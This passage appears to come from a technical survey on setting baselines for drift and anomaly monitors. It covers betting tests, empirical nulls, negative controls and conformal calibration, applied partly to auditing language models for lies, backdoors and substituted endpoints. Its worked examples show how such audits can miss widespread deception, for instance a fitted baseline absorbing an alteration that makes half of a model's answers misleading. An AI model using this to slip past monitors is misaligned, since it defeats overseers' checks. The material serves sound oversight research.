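| 100 | 29 |
| 150 | 12.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 |
| 300 | 0 |

The industry's usual PSI threshold is 0.2, regardless of batch size. By a standard approximation, chance alone gives a PSI of about 0.18 with 50 rows and 0.045 with 200. This approximation doesn't fully explain the 29 alarms at 100 rows, so empty bins or the number of columns in the data may have contributed.

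The other four detectors raised alarms on three days or fewer on average, even with 50 rows. But one of them, maximum mean discrepancy, missed nearly all the drift that Singh later introduced, so raising few false alarms isn't enough to recommend a detector. Singh also says that a Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms, but the detailed counts are the same with and without it.

### Betting against the wrong mean

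A betting test does not protect against a wrong baseline. If unchanged scores really average μ₀ + δ, the multiplier averages 1 + λδ, and a bet in the right direction gains wealth even though nothing has changed. For a small error, the most profitable bet is about δ/σ². With that bet, the wealth typically reaches 1/α after about

2 ln(1/α) × (σ/δ)²

scores. A baseline mean from 100 scores is typically off by 0.1σ, which at a nominal 5% gives a false alarm after about 600 scores. More generally, a baseline from m scores becomes unreliable after about 6m new ones. A real monitor takes somewhat longer, because it has to learn which bet is profitable. But the longer it runs, the more likely it is to raise a false alarm, which defeats the purpose of an anytime-valid test.

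Leong simulated this problem with scores from the four safety classifiers, in streams of 500. With the true mean, a betting test at a nominal 5% had a false-alarm rate between 0.0% and 0.8%, depending on the classifier. With a mean estimated from 500 scores, the rate was between 1.0% and 4.5%, and with 2,000 scores it was between 0.2% and 2.2%. These rates are all below 5%, but the streams were only as long as the smaller baseline sample. Our calculation suggests the worst problems would appear in streams several times as long.

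Zhou and colleagues prove that their monitor controls the average time to a false alarm only as the calibration set grows without limit, but 30 calibration cases were enough in their experiments. This is possibly because their monitor keeps changing which feature of the data it bets on, so the errors may not accumulate in one direction. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, instead bet against an upper confidence bound on the normal rate and add the chance that this bound is wrong to their false-alarm budget.

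In Li's method, the original judge grades all 200 anchors before monitoring begins, and the baseline is the average gap between its grades and the human grades. Later grades come from random draws from the same 200 anchors, so Li doesn't have to estimate the mean of a larger population. But this baseline is exact only if an unchanged judge gives the same answer the same grade every time. If its grades vary, a single pass over the anchors gives only an estimate of the baseline.

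### Real changes that do no harm

A model's answers can vary even when the model hasn't changed. In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) sent the same prompts to two models 20 or 30 times each at temperature 0, a setting that should always select the most probable token. The number of distinct answers divided by the number of runs averaged 0.24 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.09 for Llama 3.1 8B. With 30 runs, 0.24 corresponds to about seven different answers, while a perfectly repeatable model would score 0.03. Slightly rewording the prompts raised the averages to 0.57 and 0.27. A monitor that looks for any change in the text would therefore raise constant alarms, even though many differences may be harmless paraphrases.

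A model's performance can also vary with the time of day and the day of the week. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) gave a fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours for about three months. Scores ran from 0 to 1 and averaged 0.632, with no upward or downward trend. But daily and weekly cycles accounted for about 20% of the variance in the three-hourly averages, and together they moved the expected score by up to 0.139 between its highest and lowest points. The true swing may be somewhat smaller, because Tschisgale and Wulff selected the strongest cycles from the same data they used to measure it.

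Even so, a swing of that size would be enough to cause a false alarm. If a team collected 50 baseline answers at the peak and 50 new ones at the trough, the difference would be about 2.7 standard errors. A baseline that covers several whole weeks would avoid this. Tschisgale and Wulff suggest that providers may save computation when demand is high, for example by sending requests to a compressed model, but they did not test this. If they are right, some users would consider the change harmful.

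Changes in what people ask can have a larger effect. Leong monitored a classifier that scores prompts for harmfulness, using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the distribution of recent scores with a reference sample. The false-alarm rate was 4.3% on benign prompts like those in the reference sample, but rose to 23.4% on a mixture of benign prompts from five sources, including code, creative writing and longer conversations. Recalibrating the threshold on the mixture reduced the rate to 2.6%.

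Creative writing was the main cause of the extra false alarms, although it made up only about 7.5% of the mixture. The classifier had wrongly rated 62% of the creative prompts as unsafe, and Leong removed those before the test. Real traffic would include them, so the false alarm rate could rise even more in deployment. But the test used only one classifier and a constructed mixture, and results for a different detector were contradictory. CUSUM, which adds up small deviations over time, raised false alarms in nearly every stream in one run, but its false alarm rate hardly changed in another run of nominally the same experiment.

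The normal range can also differ between models. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* tested monitors on 100-turn conversations in which a model tracked facts such as stock levels. In one version, the model received a correct summary before each turn, which prevented the early decline in accuracy that had contaminated the baseline. The study used GPT-4o-mini to develop an alarm rule for falling coherence, then applied the rule unchanged to two other models.

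| Model | Alarms when question difficulty stayed the same | Alarms when difficulty changed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | 6 of 12 conversations | 11 of 18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3 of 12 | 16 of 18 |

If the true false-alarm rate were 5%, three or more alarms in 12 conversations would happen only about 2% of the time, and six almost never. On Llama, the rule raised an alarm nearly as often without a change as with one. Its thresholds had to be set again for each model, but 12 unchanged conversations are too few for that. Even if none of them raises an alarm, the false-alarm rate could be as high as 22%. Ruling out a rate above 5% with 95% confidence takes 59 conversations with no alarms.

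### The cost of recalibrating

In Leong's test, reweighting the old calibration cases to resemble new traffic mostly failed, but recalibration worked because all the new traffic was known to be benign. In deployment, nobody may know whether recent data are normal, and a monitor that keeps recalibrating on them can stop flagging a fault. *The Price of Self-Calibration* (2026) studies monitors that adjust their own thresholds to keep the alarm rate at a target. They succeed even when the data change in arbitrary ways, but they also adjust to slow faults that resemble harmless drift. The alarm rate stays on target while this happens, so it gives the operator no warning.

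Suppose quality falls by 0.01 standard deviations a week, and a monitor compares 1,000 scores from each week with 1,000 from the week before. A one-sided test at 5% would raise about four alarms a year, compared with 2.6 if nothing were wrong. By the end of the year, quality would have fallen by about half a standard deviation. A comparison with the first week would almost certainly detect that decline, but it would also detect a year of harmless changes. Leong recommends a rolling reference window for long deployments. Keeping a fixed baseline as well would let the operator see slow changes and investigate whether they matter.

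### Did the system change, or the judge?

When a language model serves as the judge of a product's answers, grades may fall because the product got worse or because the judge became stricter. Li's anchors, a fixed set of 200 answers that humans also graded, can distinguish the two because the product can't affect them. If the judge's grades for these answers move away from the human grades, the judge must have changed.

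Li runs one betting test on the product's grades and another on the anchors. If only the product test raises an alarm, Li concludes that the system changed. If the anchor test raises an alarm first, or within a set number of items after the product test does, Li concludes that the judge changed. The waiting period matters because a stricter judge also lowers the product's grades, and the product test may react first.

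In one of Li's two tests of real changes to the judge, a newer model replaced the original and graded most criteria slightly more generously, by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 anchors and one re-grading for every five items, the anchor test detected the change in 60 of 60 streams on one dataset and 50 of 60 on the other. With 50 anchors and one re-grading for every 20 items, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 streams on each dataset. The rule never attributed the change to the product, but this was an easy case because the product test checks only for falling grades.

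The harder case was a new prompt instructing the same judge to grade more strictly. Li tested it with and without a simultaneous decline in the product, for 120 streams per dataset.

| Waiting period | Judge change blamed on the product, first dataset | Second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 50 items | 29 of 120 | 5 of 120 |
| 150 items | 18 of 120 | 1 of 120 |
| 300 items | 10 of 120 | 0 of 120 |

The rule did better on the second dataset because the new prompt lowered grades more there, so the anchor test reacted sooner. A longer waiting period delays a finding that the product is at fault but doesn't weaken the limit on false alarms from the anchors.

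When the rule reports that the judge has changed, the product may have declined too. The product had declined in half of these streams, but the rule is designed to report only the judge's change, because the product's grades are unreliable until someone re-establishes the baseline. The anchors can also miss a change that affects only one kind of answer, because the test pools all topics. If people's standards change, the old human grades become a poor reference, so the anchors need new labels from time to time.

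A verdict against the system doesn't prove that the product got worse, either, because the cause could be one of the outside changes Xie lists. Harder questions from users, for example, would lower the grades of an unchanged product. An operator could check for this by also sending a fixed set of prompts through the current product. If the grades on those prompts hold steady while grades on live traffic fall, and the anchors show no change in the judge, users are most likely asking different questions.

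## Can the baseline be estimated from the data being tested?

A tester who scores thousands of cases can often estimate the baseline from those scores. This works if anomalies are rare, if few of them get ordinary scores, and if the normal scores follow a distribution of known shape. Because the data are current, the estimate adjusts to harmless changes since calibration, such as a new mix of user questions. But it also adjusts to harmful changes that affect many cases. Drug-safety researchers instead estimate the baseline from cases where they already believe there is no effect, which works only if those cases resemble the one being tested.

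### Fitting the baseline to the center of the scores

The idea of estimating the baseline from the data being tested comes from genetics. To find genes that behave differently in two groups of patients, researchers test thousands of genes and convert each result into a score. In theory, the scores of unaffected genes follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, called the theoretical null. In 2004 the statistician Bradley Efron examined a breast cancer study in which, as Jin and Cai recount, a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.58 described the data better. Efron proposed using the fitted curve as the baseline and called it the empirical null.

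Tian, Zhao and Sun (2025), in *Conformalized Multiple Testing under Unknown Null Distribution with Symmetric Errors*, show the same problem in gene-expression data from 20 insulin-sensitive people. The fitted null has a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 1.33. Its p-values are spread fairly evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be if most genes are unaffected, while those from the theoretical null are far from even.

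Efron (2007), in *Size, Power and False Discovery Rates*, lists four reasons why a theoretical null can be wrong. The data may violate the assumptions behind the formula, the groups may differ in ways nobody recorded, measurements on different patients may be correlated, and genes may be correlated with each other. A common remedy is to shuffle the patients between the groups and recompute the scores, but this corrects only the first problem.

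Efron's method starts from the two-groups model, in which every case is either normal or anomalous:

f(z) = p₀f₀(z) + (1 − p₀)f₁(z).

Here f is the distribution of all the scores, p₀ is the share of normal cases, f₀ is the null and f₁ is the distribution of anomalous scores. The probability that a case with score z is normal is then

fdr(z) = p₀f₀(z) / f(z),

which Efron calls the local false discovery rate. The ordinary false discovery rate is an average over every case beyond the threshold, so it makes the borderline cases look more certain than they are. In a prostate cancer study, 25 genes scored −3.39 or lower. Efron estimated that 10.5% of them were false discoveries, but for a gene exactly at −3.39 the estimate was 20%, and for one at −4.4 it was 1%.

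The tester can estimate f from the histogram of scores. Separating f₀ from f₁ requires an assumption, and Efron's is that nearly all the scores near the center come from normal cases. If the null is a bell curve with mean δ and standard deviation σ, then

log p₀f₀(z) = constant + (δ/σ²)z − z²/(2σ²),

which is a parabola. In central matching, the tester smooths the histogram, takes its logarithm and fits a parabola near the center. The curvature gives σ, the slope then gives δ, and the height gives p₀.

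For an HIV study of 7,680 genes, this method fitted a null with mean −0.11 and standard deviation 0.75, and estimated a normal share of 93%. With the fitted null, 151 genes had a local false discovery rate below 20%. Only 20 of them stayed below 20% with the theoretical null, which was too wide for these data.

### A worked example

A simpler method uses the median as the mean of the null and computes its standard deviation from the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the scores. For a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, that width is 1.349, so

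σ = interquartile range / 1.349.

Suppose 10,000 scores have a median of 0.3 and an interquartile range of 1.80. The fitted standard deviation is 1.33, so a score of 4 is about 2.8 standard deviations above the fitted mean. Its p-value is 0.0028 under the fitted null and 0.00003 under the theoretical null. If all 10,000 cases are normal, about 28 of them will score 4 or higher, and an auditor who relied on the theoretical null, which predicts 0.3, would wrongly report those 28 as very strong anomalies.

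### When the fit goes wrong

The median and interquartile range barely depend on how extreme the anomalies are, but they do depend on how many there are. In the table below, normal scores have mean 0 and anomalies have mean 4, both with a standard deviation of 1. The tester fits the null to all the scores and sets the threshold for a nominal false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

| Share of anomalies | Fitted mean | Fitted standard deviation | Realized false-alarm rate | Detection rate |
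|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (correct null) | 0 | 1 | 0.1% | 82% |
| 1% | 0.01 | 1.01 | 0.08% | 81% |
| 5% | 0.07 | 1.07 | 0.04% | 74% |
| 10% | 0.14 | 1.15 | 0.01% | 62% |
| 20% | 0.32 | 1.49 | below 0.0001% | 18% |

Anomalies widen the fitted null and make one another harder to detect, so detection is worst when anomalies are most common. Unnoticed lies in a calibration set widen the null in the same way.

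Central matching is less sensitive to this problem because it uses only the shape of the peak. Efron simulated 1,500 scores, 10% of them anomalies with an average of 3. Central matching gave an average fitted mean of 0.02 and standard deviation of 1.02. By our calculation, the median and interquartile range would give about 0.13 and 1.13. Efron reports that central matching is nearly unbiased when more than 90% of cases are normal, but its estimates vary more between samples than those of a method that fits a truncated bell curve.

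Neither method works if many anomalies score near the center. If a lie scores like an honest answer, the fit counts it as one, and the mistake can't be detected from the scores alone.

The shape of the null matters most at strict thresholds, because the tester fits the center and then extrapolates to the tail. For the heavy-tailed scores in the earlier example, a bell curve with the correct standard deviation gave a false-alarm rate of 0.31% instead of the nominal 0.1%. Fitting the bell curve to the interquartile range raises the rate to 0.47%, because the heavy-tailed distribution has a narrower center than a bell curve with the same standard deviation, which makes the fitted standard deviation 7% too small. Tian and colleagues warn that real nulls often have heavier tails than a bell curve, for example because of unrecorded differences between cases.

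A tester who knows that the null has some other shape can fit that shape instead. *Empirical Null and False Discovery Rate Inference for Exponential Families* (Schwartzman, 2008) extends central matching to several standard distributions, including the chi-squared. This would suit detectors that flag unusual activations by their squared Mahalanobis distance, which follows a chi-squared distribution when the activations are jointly normal. Schwartzman also found that the usual estimates of the false discovery rate are too low in the far tail, where there are few scores, so the most extreme cases may look more certain to be anomalous than they are.

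### How many anomalies are too many?

Roquain and Verzelen (2019), in *False discovery rate control with unknown null distribution*, compare testers who must estimate the null with one who knows it. Their null is a bell curve with unknown mean and standard deviation, and the anomalies can follow any distributions at all. They ask whether any procedure can keep the false discovery rate at its target and still find as many anomalies as the tester who knows the null. They prove that, for large n, this is possible only if the number of anomalies is of smaller order than

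n / log n,

where n is the number of cases. Below that limit, a simple procedure succeeds. The tester plugs robust estimates of the mean and standard deviation into the usual p-values and then applies a standard method for controlling the false discovery rate. Well above the limit, every procedure either exceeds the target or finds fewer anomalies.

A rough calculation shows where the logarithm comes from. Finding a few anomalies among n cases requires a threshold about √(2 log n) standard deviations from the mean. If the fitted standard deviation is off by a small fraction e, the tail probability at that threshold changes by a factor of about exp(2e log n), so e must be much smaller than 1/log n to keep that factor close to 1. As the table shows, k anomalies can shift the fitted standard deviation by a fraction of about k/n, so k/n must also be much smaller than 1/log n.

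For 10,000 cases, n/log n is about 1,090, or 11% of the total. For a million cases, it is about 7%. The theorem describes how the limit grows but leaves out constant factors, so these figures aren't exact cutoffs. Roquain and Verzelen consider routine use of fitted nulls questionable when anomalies make up around 10% of the data. Deception is probably much rarer in ordinary traffic, but it could easily exceed 10% in a test designed to provoke lying.

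The limit is less strict if anomalies only raise the score, because the tester can then learn the null from the low scores. Roquain and Verzelen cite earlier work in which this performs nearly as well as knowing the null. In tests by Natarajan and colleagues, however, one kind of lie tended to score below honest answers, even though anomalies are supposed to score high.

Kotekal and Gao (2024), in *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference*, reach a more optimistic conclusion by making a stronger assumption, that an anomaly has a different mean but the same random noise as a normal case. They prove that a tester can estimate the standard deviation of the null ever more accurately as the number of cases, n, grows, as long as normal cases are in the majority. Estimating the mean ever more accurately requires the number of anomalies to be below n/2 by a margin that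 grows faster than √n.

Without the assumption about noise, the best possible squared error for the mean is of the order of

σ²(1/n + k²/n²),

where k is the number of anomalies. The median achieves this rate. If anomalies stay at 10% of the data, the second term doesn't shrink, so the error remains around a tenth of a standard deviation no matter how many cases the tester collects.

Better methods use the noise itself. Jin and Cai's method measures how strongly the scores line up with waves of increasing frequency. Normal cases share one mean, so their contributions reinforce each other, while those from anomalies of many different sizes tend to cancel out. At a high enough frequency, the remaining signal comes almost entirely from the normal cases.

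Such methods can still need a lot of data. Kotekal and Gao describe a later result by Cai and Jin for anomalies whose sizes follow a smooth distribution. If the anomalies are a fixed share of the data, the squared error of the estimated mean shrinks in proportion to 1/(log n)^(α+1), where n is the number of scores and α is above 2 and is larger for smoother distributions. With α close to 2, going from 10,000 scores to a million reduces the typical error by a little under half. The same increase reduces the error of an ordinary average by 90%.

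Kotekal and Gao's optimistic result is compatible with Roquain and Verzelen's pessimistic one because the two results concern different problems. Kotekal and Gao restrict the anomalies and study how accurately a tester can estimate the null itself, whereas Roquain and Verzelen allow any anomalies and require the estimate to be accurate enough to set a strict threshold. An auditor should rely on the pessimistic result if someone may design the anomalies to evade detection.

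### Assuming only symmetric errors

Tian and colleagues avoid fitting a bell curve by using repeated measurements of each case, such as the scores of several answers to the same prompt. They randomly split each case's measurements into two halves, average each half, and compute the sum and the difference of the two averages.

If a normal case's measurements vary symmetrically around 0, its second average is as likely to be positive as negative, so the sum and difference of its two averages have the same distribution. For an anomalous case with a true value of 2, the sum is around 4 but the difference is still around 0. The differences therefore act as a sample of normal scores from the cases being tested.

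In a simplified version of the method, if 300 sums and 30 differences exceed the same threshold, about 30 of the 300 sums are probably false discoveries. The full method first divides each sum and difference by an estimate of its noise. It keeps the false discovery rate at its target in finite samples, without assuming a bell curve or equal noise across cases.

The method estimates the width and shape of the null but assumes its center is known. If every honest answer scored 0.3 higher than it should, the shift would appear in the sums but not in the differences, so the method would count it as evidence of anomalies. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that they don't solve the problem of shifts caused by correlation between cases.

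### Shifts that disappear into the null

Kotekal and Gao give an example of such a shift. Suppose each normal score is partly its own noise and partly a factor W that all cases share:

score = √ρ W + √(1 − ρ) × own noise.

Taken alone, each score follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, but all scores in a batch share the same W. With ρ = 0.1 and W = 1, the scores in a batch have a mean of 0.32 and a standard deviation of 0.95. In a model audit, W could be a system prompt or a type of chip that affects every answer. A good reason to use a fitted null is that it removes this harmless shift.

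Estimating the baseline from the tested data also removes a harmful shift. Suppose an auditor scores 10,000 answers, and the correct baseline has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Someone has altered the model so that half the answers are slightly misleading, which raises their scores by 0.5. The combined scores still form an almost exact bell curve, with a median of 0.25 and a fitted standard deviation of 1.03.

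| Baseline | Threshold for a nominal 0.1% | Unaltered answers flagged | Altered answers flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.09 | 5 | 24 | 29 |
| Fitted to the scores | 3.44 | 1.5 | 8.3 | about 10 |

An unaltered model would also produce about 10 flags, so the total gives the auditor no reason to suspect anything, even though 5,000 answers are misleading. With the correct baseline, the evidence is overwhelming because the average score is about 25 standard errors too high. The anomalies violate both of Efron's main conditions because they are common and score near the center.

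The temperature fit in *API-TAIL* has a similar weakness, since it would miss a substitute whose answers all looked like the promised model's at another temperature. A fitted null can show which cases differ from the rest of a batch, but the auditor needs a baseline from outside the batch to tell whether the whole batch has changed.

### Negative controls

Drug-safety researchers often have only one drug to test, so they can't learn the null from thousands of similar results. They also work with medical records, in which the people who take a drug differ from those who don't, and adding more patients doesn't reduce the resulting bias. In *Interpreting observational studies*, Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues (2014) measure this bias with negative controls, which in their study are drugs that nobody believes cause the side effect in question.

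They reproduced three published analyses and then applied the same methods to the control drugs. About 5% of the controls should have been significant by chance, but 17 of 34 were in one analysis and 33 of 46 were in each of the other two. In the second analysis, of stomach bleeding, a typical control drug appeared to multiply the odds of bleeding by about 2.5.

To correct for this, they assume that the biases of different drugs follow a bell curve, and they estimate its mean μ and standard deviation τ from the controls. The fit allows for the random error in each control's result, so that noise doesn't count as bias. For a new result y with standard error s, the calibrated p-value is

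p = 2 × [1 − Φ(|y − μ| / √(τ² + s²))],

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below x. If μ and τ are both 0, this is the ordinary p-value.

In that second analysis, the antidepressant sertraline was associated with more than double the odds of bleeding, with an ordinary p-value below 0.001. The calibrated p-value was 0.71, because the result was typical of drugs with no effect. In another analysis, the link between the tuberculosis drug isoniazid and liver injury remained significant after calibration, with a p-value of 0.01.

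The formula also helps prevent a small baseline error from dominating a test on a large batch, because s shrinks as the batch grows but τ doesn't. Schuemie and colleagues found that methods like Efron's, which work on scores already divided by their standard errors, let a large sample make up for bias, so very common drugs with effects barely above zero still came out as significant.

### Evidence for and against calibration

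Calibration brought the number of significant controls down to 2 of 34, 5 of 46 and 3 of 46. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* (Schuemie, Bu and colleagues, 2023) then tested calibration in a setting much like drift monitoring. The study checked records of H1N1 flu vaccinations once a month for nine months, using as controls 93 outcomes that the vaccine shouldn't affect, such as a bruised toe. One design compared vaccinated people with patients from the previous year, and the other compared them with the same people at other times. The table shows how many controls raised an alarm at a nominal 5%.

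| Corrections used | Compared with the previous year | Compared with themselves |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 4.3% |
| Repeated testing only | 18.3% | 2.2% |
| Negative controls only | 10.8% | 5.4% |
| Both | 5.4% | 4.3% |

In the first design, bias caused more false alarms than repeated testing did, and the false-alarm rate came close to 5% only with both corrections. The second design had little bias, so calibration made little difference.

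Both studies checked the method by calibrating each control against the other controls. This shows that the controls resemble one another, but not that they resemble the drug or vaccine under test. The method assumes that they do, which the 2023 study calls "a leap of faith", though a smaller one than assuming no bias at all.

*Limitations of empirical calibration of p-values using observational data* (2016) concludes that routine use of calibration is premature. In its tests, calibration could make the false-alarm rate too low when the assumptions were slightly wrong and too high when they were badly wrong, and nobody knows how wrong they are in real studies. Calibration also made the test miss substantially more real effects. The original proposal also predicted many more missed effects, and presented better study design as the long-term solution.

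A recent medical study shows why this drawback matters. *Psychological stress documentation and subsequent risk of chronic inflammatory skin diseases* used 22 negative controls, of which 10 were significant before calibration and none afterwards. None of its eight main results was significant after calibration either. Stress may have no effect on these diseases, or calibration may have hidden real effects, and we can't tell which from the p-values.

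How well calibration works depends on how well the controls match the case under test. In *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios*, Hwang, Quiroz and Gallego (2022) simulated several kinds of bias and calibrated confidence intervals instead of p-values. Calibration worked best when the bias came from an unmeasured factor. Controls helped a lot when they shared the bias of the case under test, but only slightly when they were unsuitable.

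A control must have no real effect, but it must also be open to the same biases as the effect being tested. Schuemie and colleagues give the last digit of a person's zip code as a bad control for a nutrition study, because it has no effect on health but isn't subject to the study's biases either. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) warns that researchers can't verify whether controls share the right bias. It cites a review of 184 papers that used negative controls, of which only 4.3% gave a reason to expect this.

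Some controls may also have real effects or unusual biases. *The Fine Art of Tolerance* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) fits two bell curves to the controls and uses the majority's curve as the null. In simulations with 10% to 30% invalid controls, the standard method often missed its 5% target, while the new method met it in most cases. The new method applies Efron's approach to the controls, and likewise depends on most of them being valid.

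### Negative controls in model audits

An auditor could use the same formula to check whether an API serves the promised model. The controls would be endpoints that the auditor knows to be honest, preferably on different hardware and with different settings. Suppose their average scores differ from those of a local copy by 0.02 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05 between endpoints after allowing for sampling error. The suspect endpoint differs by 0.10, with a standard error of 0.01 from 10,000 responses. An ordinary test finds a difference of 10 standard errors. The calibrated test gives

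(0.10 − 0.02) / √(0.05² + 0.01²) = 1.57,

for a p-value of 0.12. Some honest endpoints differ from the local copy by about as much, so the auditor has little reason to accuse this one.

The calibrated test is also much less sensitive. At a 5% significance level, it detects a change 80% of the time only if the change is at least 0.14 beyond the average bias. Without variation between endpoints, 0.03 would be enough. Collecting more responses would barely help, so to detect smaller changes the auditor would need a score that varies less between honest endpoints.

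The number of controls also matters, because the formula treats the estimates of μ and τ as exact. If sampling error is negligible and the biases follow a bell curve, a test designed for a 5% false-alarm rate actually has a rate of about 15% with 5 controls, 7% with 20 and 6% with 50. The 2023 vaccine study describes 50 to 100 controls as typical. Auditors can easily produce that many honest answers, but honest endpoints or clean fine-tunes are harder to find.

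Some model audits already use parts of this approach. The clean fine-tunes in Khilar's backdoor scan serve as negative controls, but the scan sets its threshold at the highest clean score instead of computing a calibrated p-value. In one test of lie detectors, Hollinsworth and colleagues set the threshold using a model's truthful denials of goals it didn't have. These denials are better controls than everyday instructions because the model is answering the same kind of question as a model hiding something.

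Even these denials may not share every bias of the answers being tested. A model with a secret has been through extra training, which could change its scores even when it tells the truth. Truthful answers from that same model to equally sensitive questions would be better controls, but the auditor would need an independent way to know they were truthful.

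## What does conformal calibration guarantee, and when does it fail?

Conformal calibration keeps the average false-alarm rate at or below its nominal value as long as the calibration cases and the case under test are exchangeable. This holds for any score distribution because the method uses only the new score's rank among the calibration scores. Hidden anomalies in the calibration set usually make the detector flag too few cases. A shift in inputs between calibration and deployment is a more serious problem because it breaks exchangeability. Reweighting the calibration cases can restore the guarantee, but only if those cases include every kind of input that appears in deployment, and the right weights are hard to estimate for text.

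### From ranks to p-values

A tester has n calibration scores from honest answers and one new score. The conformal p-value is

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new one) / (n + 1).

If two of 99 calibration scores are higher than the new one, p = (1 + 2)/100 = 0.03.

This p-value is valid because, under exchangeability, reordering the n + 1 cases would not change their joint distribution. If the new answer is honest and there are no ties, its score is therefore equally likely to have any rank, and the p-value is that rank, counting from the highest, divided by n + 1. With 99 calibration scores, p is at most 0.03 exactly when the new score is among the top three of 100, which has a probability of 3%. In general, the probability that p is at most α is no more than α. Ties can only raise the p-value, because the formula treats an equal score like a higher one. Bashari,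 Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, add that without ties the false-alarm rate is also at least α − 1/(n + 1), so the test isn't needlessly strict when n is large.

None of this depends on the detector's quality. A detector that gives random scores also meets its nominal false-alarm rate, but it flags lies no more often than honest answers.

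The detector must treat the calibration cases and the new case alike. If a tester trains a lie detector on the same honest answers used for calibration, the detector will tend to score those answers lower than new honest ones, and the threshold will be too low. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) therefore keeps the calibration data out of training. *Full conformal novelty detection* (Lee, Popov and Ren, 2026) avoids setting data aside by training on the normal data and the test data together, with a procedure whose result doesn't change if the cases being compared are swapped. The paper applies this method to malicious prompts, where labeled data are expensive.

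### The smallest possible p-value

With n calibration cases, a conformal p-value can't be below 1/(n + 1), so flagging at 0.1% requires at least 999 cases. With 200, the lowest possible p-value is about 0.5%, so a detector run at 0.1% never raises an alarm, however extreme the answer.

A tester who wants to control the false discovery rate may need far more. The usual method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, sorts the m p-values in a batch. It finds the largest k for which the kth smallest p-value is at most αk/m, and flags those k cases. Even if all m₁ anomalies in the batch have the lowest possible p-value, the procedure is certain to flag them only if

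n + 1 ≥ m / (αm₁).

Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026), in *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation*, calculate how this affects a perfect detector, which scores every anomaly above every normal case. With 1,000 calibration cases, a batch of 1,000 and a target of 10%, the detector finds all the anomalies if there are ten, but only 3% of them on average if there are five. For a million transcripts containing 100 lies, the condition requires about 100,000 calibration answers at the same target.

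More calibration data won't help much if the anomalies score only moderately high. Hennhöfer and Preisach ran three detectors on eight tabular datasets, with 2,000 calibration cases and batches of 100 that contained five anomalies. The detection rate was below 15% in 17 of the 24 combinations, and doubling the calibration set from 1,000 to 2,000 changed the rate by at most 3.3 percentage points. AUROC was again a poor predictor of the detection rate. One detector with an AUROC of 0.970 found 4% of the anomalies in one dataset, while another with an AUROC of 0.867 found 34% in a different dataset.

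### One calibration set can be unlucky

The conformal guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the tester could have drawn. An operator has only one, and its realized false-alarm rate can be higher or lower than the average. If the detector flags answers that score above the rth highest of n calibration scores, the realized rate has a mean of r/(n + 1) and a standard deviation of

√[r(n + 1 − r) / ((n + 1)²(n + 2))].

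| Calibration cases | Nominal rate | Standard deviation of the realized rate |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5% | 1.5 points |
| 999 | 1% | 0.31 points |
| 999 | 0.1% | 0.10 points |
| 9,999 | 0.1% | 0.03 points |

With 200 calibration cases and a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, 19 in 20 calibration sets give an actual rate between roughly 2.5% and 8%. A nominal rate of 0.1% requires at least 999 cases. With exactly 999, the threshold is the highest calibration score, and about one set in seven gives an actual rate above 0.2%. The error doesn't average out in deployment, because every alarm depends on the same threshold.

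A tester can get a stronger guarantee by using a stricter threshold. With 200 calibration cases and a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, the usual rule flags scores above the tenth-highest calibration score. Using the sixth-highest instead keeps the realized rate at or below 5% for about 94% of calibration sets, but the average rate falls to 3%.

This protection can greatly reduce the detection rate when the tester controls the false discovery rate. On the eight datasets, with 2,000 calibration cases and a target of 10%, Hennhöfer and Preisach estimated that the ordinary method exceeded the target for a median of 37% of calibration sets. An adjustment designed to protect 90% of sets reduced this figure to at most 5%, but the median detection rate fell from 10.3% to 0.7%.

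### Hidden anomalies in the calibration set

As in the earlier example of ten lies among 1,000 answers, hidden anomalies usually raise the threshold. Bashari and colleagues show how this affects the false-alarm rate. If the set contains n₀ normal cases and n₁ hidden anomalies, then

realized rate ≤ α − [n₁/(n₀ + 1)] × (1 − α − F),

where F is the share of the hidden anomalies that are expected to score at or below the threshold. If F is less than 1 − α, the realized rate is below the nominal one.

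Suppose ten of 1,010 calibration answers are lies that outscore every honest answer. At a nominal false-alarm rate of 1%, the detector flags a new answer only if at most nine calibration scores are at least as high. An honest answer that scores below all ten lies therefore can't be flagged, so the false-alarm rate falls almost to zero; the bound gives at most 0.11%.

Hidden anomalies that score low have the opposite effect. They take up places below the threshold, so more honest answers end up above it. If all ten lies score below the threshold, the bound on the false-alarm rate rises only from 1% to 1.01%, and if 200 of 1,000 calibration answers are low-scoring lies, it rises to 1.25%. Natarajan and colleagues found a kind of lie that tends to score below honest answers. Such lies would do little harm to the false-alarm rate, but the detector would still miss them.

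Deleting the highest-scoring calibration cases removes some normal cases along with the anomalies. Bashari and colleagues compared this with having people check the 50 highest-scoring cases and delete only the confirmed anomalies. The table gives averages over six image datasets at a nominal level of 1%, with detection rates relative to deleting no cases.

| Treatment of the calibration set | False alarms, 1% anomalies | False alarms, 5% anomalies | Relative detection, 1% anomalies | Relative detection, 5% anomalies |
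|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 0.4% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Delete the highest scores | 1.7% | 3.6% | 1.66 | 4.16 |
| Check 50, delete confirmed anomalies | 1.0% | 0.8% | 1.17 | 1.79 |
| Perfectly clean set | 1.0% | 0.9% | 1.17 | 1.96 |

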